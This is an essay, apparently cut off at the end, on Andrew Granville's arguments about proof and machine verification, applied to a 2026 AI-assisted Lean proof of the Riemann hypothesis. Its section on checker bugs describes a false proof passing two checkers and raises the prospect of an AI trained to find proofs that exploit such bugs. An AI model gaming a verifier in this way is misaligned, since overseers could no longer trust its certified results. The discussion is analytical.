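# Andrew Granville on understanding and verification in AI-generated mathematics

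## Andrew Granville and the two kinds of proof

Andrew Granville is a number theorist at the University of Montreal. Since 2023 he has argued that mathematicians accept a proof because a community of them has understood it, tested it and used it, and that a computer's certificate cannot replace that process. His argument bears on what mathematics gains when a machine certifies a theorem and nobody can say why it is true. That question was mostly hypothetical in 2023, but it became real in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) puts the proof at around 17 million lines of code for a proof-checking program.

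Granville works in analytic number theory, which uses the tools of calculus to study whole numbers, especially primes. His parents left school in their mid-teens, and he did not know that mathematical research existed as a career. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Mathematical Proof Is a Social Compact*, a 2023 interview, he went to graduate school partly to avoid a desk job while he sought money for a screenplay of Martin Amis's novel *The Rachel Papers*. The film project failed, but he earned a doctorate in Canada, spent a decade at the University of Georgia and took up a research chair at Montreal in 2002. He has written more than 175 papers. He also writes for wider audiences, and the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) has given him three writing awards, including the 2008 Chauvenet Prize for an article on how to tell whether a whole number is prime. In 2019 he and his sister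 Jennifer, a screenwriter, published a graphic novel about primes.

Granville began working on the nature of proof after a philosopher contacted him about some of his writing. His fullest statement is *Accepted proofs* (2023), a paper of more than sixty pages in the *Annals of Mathematics and Philosophy*. He also wrote a shorter essay, *Proof in the time of machines* (2023), for a pair of 2024 issues of the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* on AI and mathematics. In *A note from the chief editor*, Adem (2024) credits Granville with leading the project. In the 2023 interview, Granville said that a proof is there to persuade a reader that an assertion is true, and "that means verification is key". He claims that mathematicians check best when many of them look at a proof from different angles and fit it into what they already know.

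The *Bulletin* essay had an unexpected critic in Doron Zeilberger of Rutgers University, who has used computers to prove theorems for many years. He thinks that Granville and the enthusiasts for proof-checking software are both obsessed with rigour. In *Opinion 189*, Zeilberger (2024) predicted that in 100 years mathematics will be an empirical science again and worries about verifying proofs will look "moot and even laughable". Granville sent a reply. Formal checking has so far become more common, but it is too early to judge the forecast.

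In 2023 Granville wrote that there were as yet no "thinking machines", and he told Quanta Magazine that he did not see how ChatGPT could surpass people at proofs. By April 2025 he had changed his mind, saying in the magazine's *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI* that the new systems "absolutely blow apart where I thought the limitations were". He also worried about what mathematicians would lose by handing over the detailed work, because his own understanding comes "from getting your hands dirty" rather than from the bigger picture. In the abstract of a public lecture that summer, *Will AI really change how we teach and develop research-level mathematics?*, he still found many of the claims about AI less extraordinary than their promoters suggested, but he expected change to come fast.

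None of this undermines Granville's argument about what a proof is for, which if anything matters more as the machines improve. His most recent remarks seem to be in Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, from February 2026, where he says that "little linguistic issues" have made some famous papers wrong. He appears to have published nothing on the subject since, so we can only infer from his earlier writing how his argument applies to the proofs of autumn 2026.

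### Formal and intuitive proof

Mathematicians prove a statement by deriving it from statements they already accept. These derivations have to start somewhere, so some statements, called axioms, are accepted without proof. Most mathematicians today use a list of axioms called ZFC (Granville counts ten), which specifies how sets behave and can be used to build numbers, functions and nearly everything else.

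A formal proof includes every inference from the axioms to the theorem, however routine, and makes no appeal to intuition, so a machine can check it line by line. Hardly anyone publishes mathematics this way. The ordinary written proof, which Granville calls an intuitive proof, leaves routine steps to a trained reader and cites earlier papers instead of going back to the axioms.

One of his examples is the classic proof that $\sqrt{2}$ is irrational, meaning that no fraction of whole numbers equals it. The proof goes as follows.

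> Suppose some fraction equals $\sqrt{2}$, and write it as $a/b$ in lowest terms, so that no whole number above 1 divides both $a$ and $b$. Squaring gives $a^2 = 2b^2$, so $a$ is even, say $a = 2A$. Then $b^2 = 2A^2$, so $b$ is even too. But then 2 divides both $a$ and $b$, which is impossible for a fraction in lowest terms.

A first-year student can follow this proof and see why the theorem holds. The factor of 2 in the equation means that the numerator must be even, and then that the denominator must be even too, however many times the fraction has been reduced.

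The proof skips a good deal, though. Why can one always write a fraction in lowest terms? (Cancel common factors. Each cancellation makes the denominator smaller, so the process must stop.) Why does an even $a^2$ make $a$ even? Every whole number has the form $2k$ or $2k+1$, and

$$(2k+1)^2 = 2(2k^2+2k)+1,$$

which is odd, so an odd $a$ would have an odd square. To get from $a^2 = 2b^2$ to $b^2 = 2A^2$ one substitutes $2A$ for $a$, obtains $4A^2 = 2b^2$ and divides by 2. The fact about even squares then comes in a second time, for $b$, without any notice.

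$\sqrt{2}$ is a real number, so a formal proof about it has to start from some definition of the real numbers. Lean, the checking program that research mathematicians use most, builds them out of Cauchy sequences, whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another. Another program might use Dedekind cuts, which split the fractions into a lower and an upper part. Granville points out that a formal proof of the mean value theorem, a standard result in calculus, will look very different under the two definitions. The formal proof for $\sqrt{2}$ also has to carry the equation $a^2 = 2b^2$ over from real numbers to whole numbers, because "even" has a meaning only for whole numbers.

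A trained reader fills such gaps without noticing. Research papers have much larger ones, and Granville describes how mathematicians deal with them. For a difficult new result, experts first make sure they grasp the overall strategy, and then specialists check the parts that use their own techniques. They pass quickly over what looks standard and slow down where the argument departs from earlier work. Granville calls this test the community standard. People who have verified a proof this way can usually restate it in their own words and adapt its ideas to other problems, which is roughly what he means by understanding it.

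Granville cites the computer scientist Freek Wiedijk's 2006 remark that no proof checker of the time could take the short text about $\sqrt{2}$ as input and confirm it. The major systems could all have built a proof on the same idea, but at overwhelming length, and in languages so different that no system could check another's work. Computers needed more detail than people's proofs gave, and produced proofs with too much detail for people, often by a factor of more than 100. Someone therefore had to translate, and for years human volunteers did this slow work. By 2025, according to Quanta Magazine, people were writing some of the steps in Lean by hand and leaving others to AI.

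### What a proof assistant does

Lean is a proof assistant, software in which people write formal proofs and have them checked. The first such programs date from around 1970, according to Avigad's *Mathematics and the formal turn* (2023). Language models now often write the input, but a proof assistant does not itself use AI, as Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* explains; it tests whether a logical argument proves the stated claim.

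Suppose a user wants to enter the lemma (a small result used to prove a bigger one) that if $a^2$ is even, then $a$ is even. The user types the statement in Lean's language. If Lean's library of earlier results already contains it, or something close to it, a short command may prove it. Otherwise the user breaks the proof into steps, such as showing that every whole number is $2k$ or $2k+1$, expanding the square of $2k+1$, and showing that this square is odd. Lean either accepts each step or needs it broken down further. Commands called tactics carry out many routine inferences at once, so the user doesn't have to type each one. Once Lean accepts the lemma, it can join the library, and later proofs can cite it. In a proof with ten lemmas, Granville writes, the assistant will verify some quickly and need more details for others.

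Granville is a little generous when he describes the proof assistant as determining whether a statement is "obviously" true or false from its current library. When Lean fails to prove a statement, the user learns only that it found no proof with the means it had. The lemma may be false, or true but hard, or the user may have stated it badly.

Granville grants that formalising a proof has benefits. The user has to spell out steps that a colleague would accept without explanation, and people who have done it often report that they learned a lot about their own proof. But the benefit goes to whoever spells out the steps, which may not be a person when an AI model writes the formal proof.

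A machine check confirms that each step of a proof follows by the rules from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results in the system. Yates (2026) observes in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that this is a far stricter test than asking a second language model whether an argument looks convincing. Experts still have to compare the theorem in the code with the one everyone had in mind.

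This comparison can be harder than it sounds. Granville gives an example from Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading advocate of Lean, in which two imaginary users formalise Pythagoras's theorem. One puts the triangle in the coordinate plane with its right angle at the origin and calculates the length of the long side as an integral. The other follows Euclid, working in an abstract plane and defining only what it means for two shapes to have the same area, without defining area as a number. Both proofs can be valid, but they prove different statements. Lean can verify either proof but cannot choose between the statements. Definitions cause similar trouble in research. Granville mentions that different users have put inconsistent definitions into Lean (they corrected the ones they found), and that "topos" means subtly different things to a geometer and a logician.

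A machine check also does not show whether a theorem is interesting or important, or why it is true. The few lines on $\sqrt{2}$ do explain why their result is true. A formal version contains the same idea somewhere, but in 2023 Granville considered such proofs unreadable for people. He expected this to improve, and pointed to software by Patrick Massot and colleagues that converts a formal proof into ordinary-looking text. The reader can expand any step, and then the steps inside it, until nothing needs further explanation. This makes each step easier to follow, but it is less clear whether it would also show the plan of a very long proof.

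Finally, a machine check holds only relative to the axioms behind it. Granville recounts that Gottlob Frege's axioms turned out to contradict one another, and that the system Bertrand Russell and Alfred Whitehead replaced them with was so cumbersome that even 2 + 2 = 4 took a vast amount of space. In the 1920s David Hilbert proposed to stop searching for self-evident truths and accept any axioms that were consistent, meaning that nobody could derive both a statement and its negation from them. He hoped to find axioms that were also complete, meaning that they would settle every mathematical claim. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that this hope could not be fulfilled. If a consistent system is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and a machine could list its axioms, then some true statements about whole numbers have no proof in it, and it cannot prove its own consistency. (Granville's wording is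 looser, as he admits.) He compares mathematicians to people in the penthouse of a tower who know about a fire in the basement and go on adding floors. He concludes that mathematicians have to choose their axioms by judgement, and that computers offer no way round the limits, because in principle a computer and a person following rules can derive exactly the same theorems. Both conclusions are right, but neither gives anyone a reason to doubt the proof about $\sqrt{2}$ or any other particular formal proof. The fact that some truths cannot be proved in a system is no evidence that the proofs it does allow are wrong. A case against the certainty of machine checks needs other grounds, and Granville looks for them in the way people write, run and read formal proofs.

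## Why Granville doubts that a machine check gives objective certainty

Granville never sets out his case as a list of premises, but it comes down to roughly this:

1. Experts accept a proof when they grasp its plan and can check its parts.
2. Such a proof is robust. It may well contain small mistakes, but people who understand the plan can repair them.
3. A formal proof is fragile. Nobody can read most of it, so one error casts doubt on an unknown amount of the rest.
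4. A machine check depends on hardware, on software and on whatever someone typed in, and all of these can be wrong.
5. So a machine check is strong evidence for a theorem, but it does not establish objective truth.

This conclusion is modest, since a defender of formal proof can admit that any physical process can go wrong. Granville made a much stronger claim, and one more worth testing, in his 2023 interview with Quanta Magazine, where he doubted that Lean is "any more secure than most things done by humans".

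Granville also distrusts the word "objective". He points out that people once treated Bible verses as an objective refutation of Copernicus, and that 17th-century mathematicians mostly accepted calculus proofs that used infinitely small quantities, which later mathematicians rejected. He writes that calling something objectively true is rhetoric "designed to quell doubt". I don't think these examples are very convincing.

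The theorems of calculus largely survived changes to their proofs, and people's misuse of a word does not show that it never applies. The case for doubting that a machine check gives objective certainty therefore has to rest on how proofs and checkers fail.

### What experts check

Granville describes the community standard from his own experience as a referee. He once spent weeks on a 104-page paper for a top journal and still did not check every detail, because he trusted the authors' technique. This seems to be normal. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024) reports on 95 interviews, 87 of them with journal editors. Referees seldom read a paper line by line. They check the key places and anything that looks suspicious, and they take the author's reputation into account. They rarely find a plain mistake, and more often report a gap they cannot follow. The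 editors accepted that errors get through, but believed that the community would eventually find the ones in important papers. Errors in less important papers could still go unnoticed.

So Granville is right about how experts accept proofs. His claim that the results are robust is harder to assess, and his best story about it gives evidence both for and against it.

Primes near a large number $n$ lie about $\log n$ apart on average (the natural logarithm), which is about 14 near a million. In 2003 Dan Goldston and Cem Yildirim announced that some gaps are far smaller than this. However small a fraction $\varepsilon$ one chooses,

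$$p_{k+1}-p_k < \varepsilon \log p_k$$

for infinitely many $k$, where $p_k$ is the $k$th prime. At the time nobody could prove this even for $\varepsilon = 1/10$. Their preprint gave the new part of the argument in full but only sketched some of the technical lemmas. These resembled results already in the literature, so experts believed them, and prominent mathematicians told the press what a breakthrough it was.

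Granville and his colleague Soundararajan asked for more detail on two of the lemmas. The authors replied that one was proving difficult but that they expected to resolve it soon. Granville and Soundararajan developed the method further and, to their surprise, derived infinitely many prime gaps of at most 16. This was close to the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. The result felt wrong, so they retraced their steps, saw that the unresolved lemma was too strong, and found a counterexample to it. The lemma involved integrals in many variables, and a step that works in low dimensions fails in high ones.

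Goldston and Yildirim later found a correct version with Janos Pintz. Yitang Zhang, James Maynard and Terence Tao built on it, and mathematicians now know that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 246. Granville admits that the episode "highlights the issues in accepting proofs based on robustness", but sees "no obvious way to proceed otherwise".

The episode counts against community acceptance more heavily than that. The experts went wrong exactly where they relied on their experience, in accepting a lemma that looked standard. Two people found the error because it implied something too good to be true, and nobody found it by rereading the preprint. If the consequence had been less striking, the error might have gone unnoticed. The lemma could not have passed a check in Lean, because it was false and so had no proof.

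People who understood the method could repair it, but they knew this only afterwards. In the early 2000s Daniel Biss published work in topology in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals. His result also seemed feasible to experts, but a mistake in Proposition 4.5 invalidated it. Nikolai Mnev, who found the mistake, told Biss and other experts privately and went public only after four years. Experts who call a proof robust are making a prediction, and they are sometimes wrong.

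Granville infers from such cases that the less people question a proof, the more prone it is to error. (Strictly, questioning changes only the chance that an author's error survives.) He concludes that mathematicians should explain and verify every proof, including those by computer, in as many ways as possible. But the principle also supports machine checks. Biss's mistake and the stubborn lemma were both in places that experts had passed over too quickly, and a proof assistant checks the dull steps as thoroughly as the exciting ones. With a formal proof, people may instead fail to question the checker and the definitions.

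### The four colour theorem

The four colour theorem is the result that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Its proofs all follow one plan. Suppose some map needs five colours, and take the smallest such map. One part of the proof shows that this map must contain at least one arrangement of regions from a finite list. Another part shows that, whichever arrangement it contains, one could shrink it to a map that still needs five colours. But it was already the smallest such map, so no map needs five colours.

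Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken carried out this plan in 1976. They handled 1,478 arrangements with a computer program that lacked convincing documentation, and they also used a 487-step procedure that was hard to verify. Granville had heard that people found quite a few mistakes. Each was easy to fix, but there were so many that few specialists had faith in the details, even though the plan was robust.

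In 1996 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas reworked the proof of the four color theorem with 633 arrangements and 32 steps. Granville thinks that a strong mathematician in the area could check the 32 steps to their own satisfaction in a day or two. After that, he writes, no serious mathematician doubted the theorem. The 633 arrangements still needed a computer, so the community's standard of proof already allowed the use of one.

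Georges Gonthier then produced a formal proof of both parts in Coq, another proof assistant. Anyone who doubts the theorem now has to doubt hardware and software that many other calculations also use, and Granville says that this "feels more robust". This concession is important because if mathematicians can come to trust a checker through use, much as they come to trust a theorem, then they can also trust an unreadable formal proof that it has checked, and it is no longer clear why Granville should call such a proof fragile.

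### Scholze's theorem in Lean

Granville's third case is the most favourable to proof assistants, and he uses it to argue that they work best when they resemble a careful colleague. Peter Scholze, who won the Fields Medal in 2018, had proved a very technical theorem with Dustin Clausen but was unsure of part of the argument, so he asked for a formal verification. A team that included Johan Commelin entered the manuscript into Lean line by line, and Lean displayed the current goal at each stage. When they got stuck, they asked Scholze, and sometimes the next step turned out to be unclear on paper too. In June 2021, Lean accepted the part he had worried about.

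The work revealed at least one mistake in the proof, which assumed that a certain infimum was a minimum. The infimum of a set is its greatest lower bound, which need not belong to the set. For example, the numbers 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on have infimum 0, but none of them is the smallest. The proof needed some modification, and Scholze said this was precisely the kind of oversight he had feared.

Scholze also learned "what actually made the proof work". He could make parts of it more explicit and work out key constants. He also realised that a weaker theorem was enough in one place, which let him drop stable homotopy theory, an advanced branch of topology. Gonthier had reported something similar about the four colour theorem. But Scholze could not read the finished formal proof, which was tens of thousands of lines long, about 20 times the length of the original.

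His exchange with the team persuaded him. They kept running into the nasty details he had expected, and some he had not. He told Granville that he would have been "extremely suspicious" if he had only been told that everything was correct, because he was completely sure that he had made some slips. It made no difference to him whether the checker was a computer or Ofer Gabber, a mathematician known for insisting on the right details.

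Scholze's suspicion is sensible, but it depends on his knowing that his manuscript contained slips. A report that found none would have been evidence that nobody had looked properly. He would have had less reason to worry if the report had come with a list of repairs, or with a formal proof that other people could run through their own checkers, but he would still have missed most of what he learned. Granville treats the report's reliability and what Scholze learned as one issue, and only the reliability bears on whether the theorem is true.

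### Bugs in the checker

Granville cites figures from Thomas Hales that commercial software has about one bug per 100 lines, and even the space programme's software has perhaps one per 10,000. At the space programme's rate, the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof would contain 1,700 bugs.

But a formal proof with a wrong step fails the check, whereas a payroll program with a bug will usually run and pay somebody the wrong amount. The tactics that fill in routine inferences may contain bugs, and so may an AI model that writes the code, but their output must become an explicit proof, which a small program called the kernel checks rule by rule. A false step can get through only if there is a fault in the kernel or in something it runs on, such as the chip. The bug rate therefore matters for the kernel, which is tiny compared with the proofs it checks.

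Computer chips are sometimes faulty. In June 1994 Thomas Nicely, who was computing a constant in number theory, discovered that Intel's Pentium chip got some divisions wrong. Granville writes that Intel had already known about the flaw and kept quiet. The eventual recall cost $475 million. Nicely noticed the errors by comparing his results with known answers, which can't be done for a new theorem.

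Granville proposes repeating the check on computers with different chips and software, so that the programs in effect check one another. If two sufficiently independent systems agree, he writes, "we can safely ignore these computer implementation problems", although this is still no guarantee. He noted that the programs would need a common language. Lean can now export a proof in a form that separate checkers read, and Lean's Kernel Arena tests different checkers on valid and invalid proofs and ranks them first by how few invalid proofs they accept. This is close to what he proposed, at least within Lean.

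This arrangement failed in July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. The disproof was wrong, but Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a slightly outdated version of nanoda, the main independent checker. According to the release note from Lean (2026), the kernel had skipped a check, and a malicious program could have used the flaw to prove any theorem. Nanoda's flaw was unrelated, and its developers had only just fixed it.

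The developers, whom the forum user skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, maintain that independent checking still works, since it took two distinct bugs to defeat it. That is fair, but Granville's remedy depends on errors occurring in different systems by chance, and this proof relied on both bugs at once. If somebody searches for a proof that will pass, or trains an AI model to do so, two bugs in the same place need not be a coincidence.

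A third checker, from the *Lean4Lean* project to write a checker for Lean in Lean itself, also had the kernel's bug because its developers had copied that part of the design. *Lean4Lean* (2024) explains that testing tends to miss such bugs because they are rare and usually involve errors the developer never thought of. Granville makes the same point with an example from Alan Turing, in which a rule tells you to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but not what to do when both come on. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

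All this supports Granville's doubt about guarantees, but it gives less support to his claim that formal proofs are fragile. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the report, while Vladimir Voevodsky, another Fields medallist, took 15 years to acknowledge a mistake in his own work after hearing of it. The comparison is a little unfair, since a missing check is much easier to fix than a gap in a deep proof. Once the kernel is fixed, anyone can run the old proofs through it again. Lean's users have formalised more than 270,000 theorems, according to Lean (2026), and nobody has to reread them to find out which still pass.

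### Checking the right statement

A kernel cannot detect an error in a definition. According to the Lean manual, the blue check marks beside a proved theorem rely on the definitions in the file and its imports being correct. A stricter tool compares the theorem with a separate file that holds the intended statement, but according to Lean's documentation, this comparison is meaningful only if the statement in that file is correct.

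Buzzard's two versions of Pythagoras's theorem, one in coordinates and one after Euclid, show how a formalization can go wrong. In Euclid's version, the square on the longest side has the same area as the squares on the other two sides together, and the user has to define "the same area" without using numbers. If a bad definition made any two shapes count as having the same area, the theorem would be trivial and Lean would accept a one-line proof. The result would still look like Pythagoras's theorem to anyone who did not read the definition. Even when both versions are sound, a mathematician who wants to use one in place of the other must also prove that the abstract plane matches the coordinate plane and that "the same area" agrees with area as a number.

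Prime gaps provide a simpler example of how a formal statement can fail to capture the intended theorem. The theorem is that there are infinitely many pairs of different primes $p$ and $q$ with $|p-q| \le 246$. If the formal version doesn't require $p$ and $q$ to be different, it can be proved trivially by pairing each prime with itself.

Correct definitions can mislead too. *Some Junk Theorems in Lean* collects theorems that Lean accepts and many mathematicians find upsetting, such as the theorem that the third coordinate of a rational number is a bijection, a perfect one-to-one pairing. Lean stores a fraction as a numerator, a denominator and some proofs about them. The third coordinate is one of these proofs, which Lean treats as functions. The theorem is true, but it describes only how Lean stores fractions.

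All of these mistakes can occur without a bug in the checker, so even a hundred independent checkers would not detect them. But they are much easier to look for than an error in a long proof. A person has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, which for a famous conjecture may be short and well used, and can test them by proving simple consequences that ought to hold. Granville's advice to look at a proof from many perspectives is most useful here, and applying it to the statement and definitions takes far less work than understanding the whole proof.

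### Avigad's standard view

Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University bases mathematical correctness on formal proof. On what he calls the standard view, a statement is a theorem if and only if a suitable formal version of it has a formal derivation. A referee's judgement that a result is correct "stands or falls with the existence of such a formal derivation", whether or not the referee realises it.

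Philosophers hold stronger and weaker versions of this view. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) describes a version in which an ordinary proof already contains the information needed to build the formal one. Jody Azzouni holds a milder version. According to *Why Do We Believe Theorems?* (2014), he thinks that ordinary proofs indicate derivations that a machine could check, without being reducible to them, and that this explains why mathematicians agree so readily. His opponents explain the agreement by the meaning of mathematical ideas and by social factors, and Granville's view is closer to theirs.

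Granville replies that Avigad's definition assumes formal derivations are infallible, and that it reflects one group's interests rather than a consensus. He adds, with some irony, that Clausen and Scholze's theorem apparently became a theorem for Avigad only when Lean verified it.

This last remark does not count against the standard view, which holds that the derivation existed all along and that Lean's check changed what people knew about it. The charge of infallibility has a similar problem, because a derivation by definition contains no wrong steps, though a machine can wrongly report that it has found one. One can accept both Avigad's account of what makes a judgement correct and Granville's, which is mostly about why anyone should trust it.

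Granville's better objection is to ask which formalisation is the right one. The standard view requires a "suitable" formalisation, and Pythagoras's theorem has at least two candidates. Someone can decide which is suitable only by understanding what the theorem was supposed to mean.

Granville and Avigad also disagree about detail. Granville quotes Avigad as arguing that if people cannot reliably check even a complete derivation, then "providing strictly less information can hardly provide more confidence". Granville would rather have a clear one-page proof than a long, turgid one that spells out every detail. He is surely right about human readers, because extra detail can hide the proof's plan. But a kernel doesn't use the plan, so leaving out steps only prevents it from checking them.

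*The Sources of Certainty in Computation and Formal Systems* takes a position between the two. It holds that formal derivations are not absolutely certain, because people have to agree on the symbols and perceive them correctly, but that they arguably offer the highest objective certainty attainable. This seems about right for the steps of a proof, and it is hard to reconcile with Granville's remark that Lean may be no more secure than human work. His remark is much more plausible when applied to the choice of statement.

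Granville also points to the Clay Millennium Prizes, which offer a million dollars for solving each of seven famous problems. A solution has to appear in a refereed journal and then wait two years for general acceptance, and he takes this as a sign that the people who wrote the rules trusted only the community. They may have, but they wrote the rules in 2000, 13 years before work on Lean began.

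## Whether a correct proof that nobody understands adds to knowledge

Granville's second argument applies even if the machine check is perfectly reliable. He holds that a proof should improve people's understanding as well as establish a truth. If it cannot do that, he asks, "what use is it to the community?" Readers who understand a proof in his sense can restate it, place it among known ideas and adapt it. An opaque proof allows none of this, so it does only part of what he expects of a proof. He compares a formal proof to a child who keeps asking "Why?" all the way back to the axioms and by then may have forgotten the original question.

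Granville said in 2025 that understanding comes "from getting your hands dirty." If he is right, someone who did none of the work may not understand a proof even from a good summary.

Opaque proofs on this scale were hypothetical in 2023. Granville mentions the mathematician Carlos Simpson's suggestion that a quantum computer might one day produce a proof without anyone knowing how it was found. Ordinary computers produced such a proof, of the Riemann hypothesis, before a quantum computer did. Granville does not appear to have commented on it.

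### The Riemann hypothesis and its proof

There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion. The integral of $1/\log t$ up to a trillion overestimates this count by only 38,263. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is in effect the claim that the error in this formula for the number of primes up to $x$ never grows much faster than $\sqrt{x}$.

Riemann stated it in terms of the zeta function,

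$$\zeta(s) = 1+\frac{1}{2^s}+\frac{1}{3^s}+\cdots = \prod_p \frac{1}{1-p^{-s}},$$

where the product runs over all primes $p$. These formulas work when the real part of $s$ is above 1, and Riemann extended the function to all other complex numbers except 1. Each value of $s$ at which the function equals zero adds a wave to the count of primes up to $x$. If the zero has real part $\beta$, the wave grows roughly like $x^\beta$. The hypothesis says that $\beta$ is exactly 1/2 for every zero, apart from some harmless ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. A single zero at 3/4 would eventually cause errors on the scale of $x^{3/4}$, which for a trillion is a billion instead of a million. The generalised Riemann hypothesis makes the same claim about related functions, which track the primes in sequences such as 7, 17, 27, 37.

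On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced that he had proved both with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) explains that the announcement was a four-page note and that there was no paper, only the Lean code. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports Alpöge's explanation that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages.

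In the note, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge calls the argument a descendant of one by Sergei Stepanov. Stepanov worked on an easier version of the hypothesis, in which curves over finite number systems replace the whole numbers. That version requires an upper bound on the number of points on a curve. Stepanov built a polynomial that vanishes $m$ times over at every point. A polynomial of degree $d$ has at most $d$ zeros, counting repetitions, so there can be at most $d/m$ points.

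Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to vanishing many times over. Alpöge found a substitute in a simplified setting. This led to the idea of using a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over primes up to $X$, Claude proposed a chain about $\sqrt{X}$ steps long. Alpöge expected this to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

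*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online guide, sketches the rest. The hard part shows that certain combinations of sums over primes stay below $x^{1/2+9\varepsilon}$, for any small $\varepsilon$, throughout intervals from $Y$ to $Y^{3/2}$ with $Y$ arbitrarily large. A zero with real part above 1/2 would contradict this bound, so no such zero exists. The zeros are symmetric about the line with real part 1/2, so none has real part below 1/2 either.

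The check took about a day. A week earlier, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on his blog Xena, Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof. The communities around Lean and its main library, Mathlib, answered all four in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The formal statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly Mathlib's statement, and several checkers in different programming languages accepted the proof. For two of these checkers, the developers have also formally proved, taking set theory for granted, that no false proof can get through.

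That last precaution matters because the false Collatz disproof of July got past two checkers. The communities also ran the checks on an exported copy of the proof, so that any malicious code in the original files could not affect them. This was probably the most thorough trial yet of Granville's proposal that different programs should referee one another. It worked, and the Riemann hypothesis is now a theorem. The communities ended by saying they looked forward to work that would "help explain the new ideas in this proof".

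### Whether the code is a proof

Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede, who both work on the philosophy of mathematics, argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that correctness is not enough. They say that mathematicians have always been able to understand the ideas in proofs and share them, and that these ideas grew out of existing mathematics and helped to extend it. A proof also gives its reader reasons that don't rest on testimony. Mathematicians do trust one another about fields they don't know, but in principle anyone can check a proof for themselves.

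In principle, anyone can read every inference in the Riemann proof. But reading the original code would take about 16 years at ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, and most lines need more than ten seconds, so nobody will do it. Buzzard has pointed out, though, that mathematicians already accept many papers that no single person understands. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, takes up about 10,000 journal pages by about a hundred authors, and mathematicians use it constantly.

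De Toffoli and Duede could reply that somebody understood each part of the classification, even if nobody understood all of it. On the day the Riemann proof was released, this was true of much of it, but not all. According to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, a volunteer project found that the final argument needs only 6.6% of the code. The rest builds the tools for it, and many of these come from established theory that Lean's library had lacked. So perhaps a million lines were new to everyone.

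Making intelligibility part of what counts as a proof also has an awkward consequence. Granville's joke about Avigad and Scholze's theorem would then work in reverse. The Riemann hypothesis would remain unproved until enough people had followed the argument, and would then become proved even though no inference had changed. It seems simpler to say that the code is a proof but lacks something mathematicians have good reason to want from one.

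### Knowing the theorem

A person can know something without being able to explain it. Most people who know that smoking causes cancer could not describe how, and most number theorists who cite the classification of finite simple groups have read little of it. Both groups know these things because they rely on a process that rarely goes wrong. The checks on the Riemann proof are such a process, and anyone with a suitable computer can repeat them instead of trusting the Lean community.

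On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI. Vakil had meant to wait another year before posting it, and the mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours later, Torres reports, Vakil added that several people had written to him about problems they had found with the help of AI models. Masullo's draft was written for human readers and may well contain ideas they can use. But on 20 November, people knew the hypothesis was true because of Alpöge's unreadable code, not because of Masullo's draft.

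That knowledge is useful straight away. Yates notes that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then". One example comes from a subject on which Granville wrote a prize-winning article. In 1976 Gary Miller devised a way to test whether a number $n$ is prime by trying out a list of smaller numbers on it. Eric Bach later showed that if the generalised hypothesis holds, the list need only go up to $2(\log n)^2$, which is about 106,000 for a number of 100 digits. Without the hypothesis, nobody could rule out that some composite number passed every one of these trials. Now somebody can, and they need no idea of what a theta lift is. (Since 2002 there has been another efficient test that never needed the hypothesis, but it is slower.)

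Granville wrote in 2023 that there is "little added value" in learning that a program claims to have verified a proof, unless the program also gives information that helps the reader understand. This was fair for Scholze's theorem, which its authors already had good reason to believe, but it is clearly too strong for the Riemann hypothesis.

Granville's argument is stronger if we distinguish using a theorem from using its proof. A special case of a conjecture by Emil Artin is that for infinitely many primes $p$, the decimal expansion of $1/p$ takes the full $p-1$ digits to repeat, as 1/7 = 0.142857142857… does. In 1967 Christopher Hooley proved this assuming a wider form of the Riemann hypothesis, about functions that belong to other number systems. Alpöge's theorem does not cover these functions. Alpöge expects the method to extend to what he calls the Extended Riemann Hypothesis, but knowing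 that the present theorem is true is not enough to extend it. Someone has to work out how the proof works and adapt it, which is what Granville means by understanding it. Claude may do much of that work too, in which case mathematics could keep growing for a while with people understanding less and less of it. Granville's argument gives a reason to regret this, but it does not show that progress would stop.

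### How quickly people began to understand it

The description "opaque" proved temporary. When Alpöge released the code, only one of its roughly 175,000 files contained comments, according to Jay. Volunteers tried to shrink it by deleting everything the final theorem didn't use, but this removed at most about 8%, and the reduced version never compiled.

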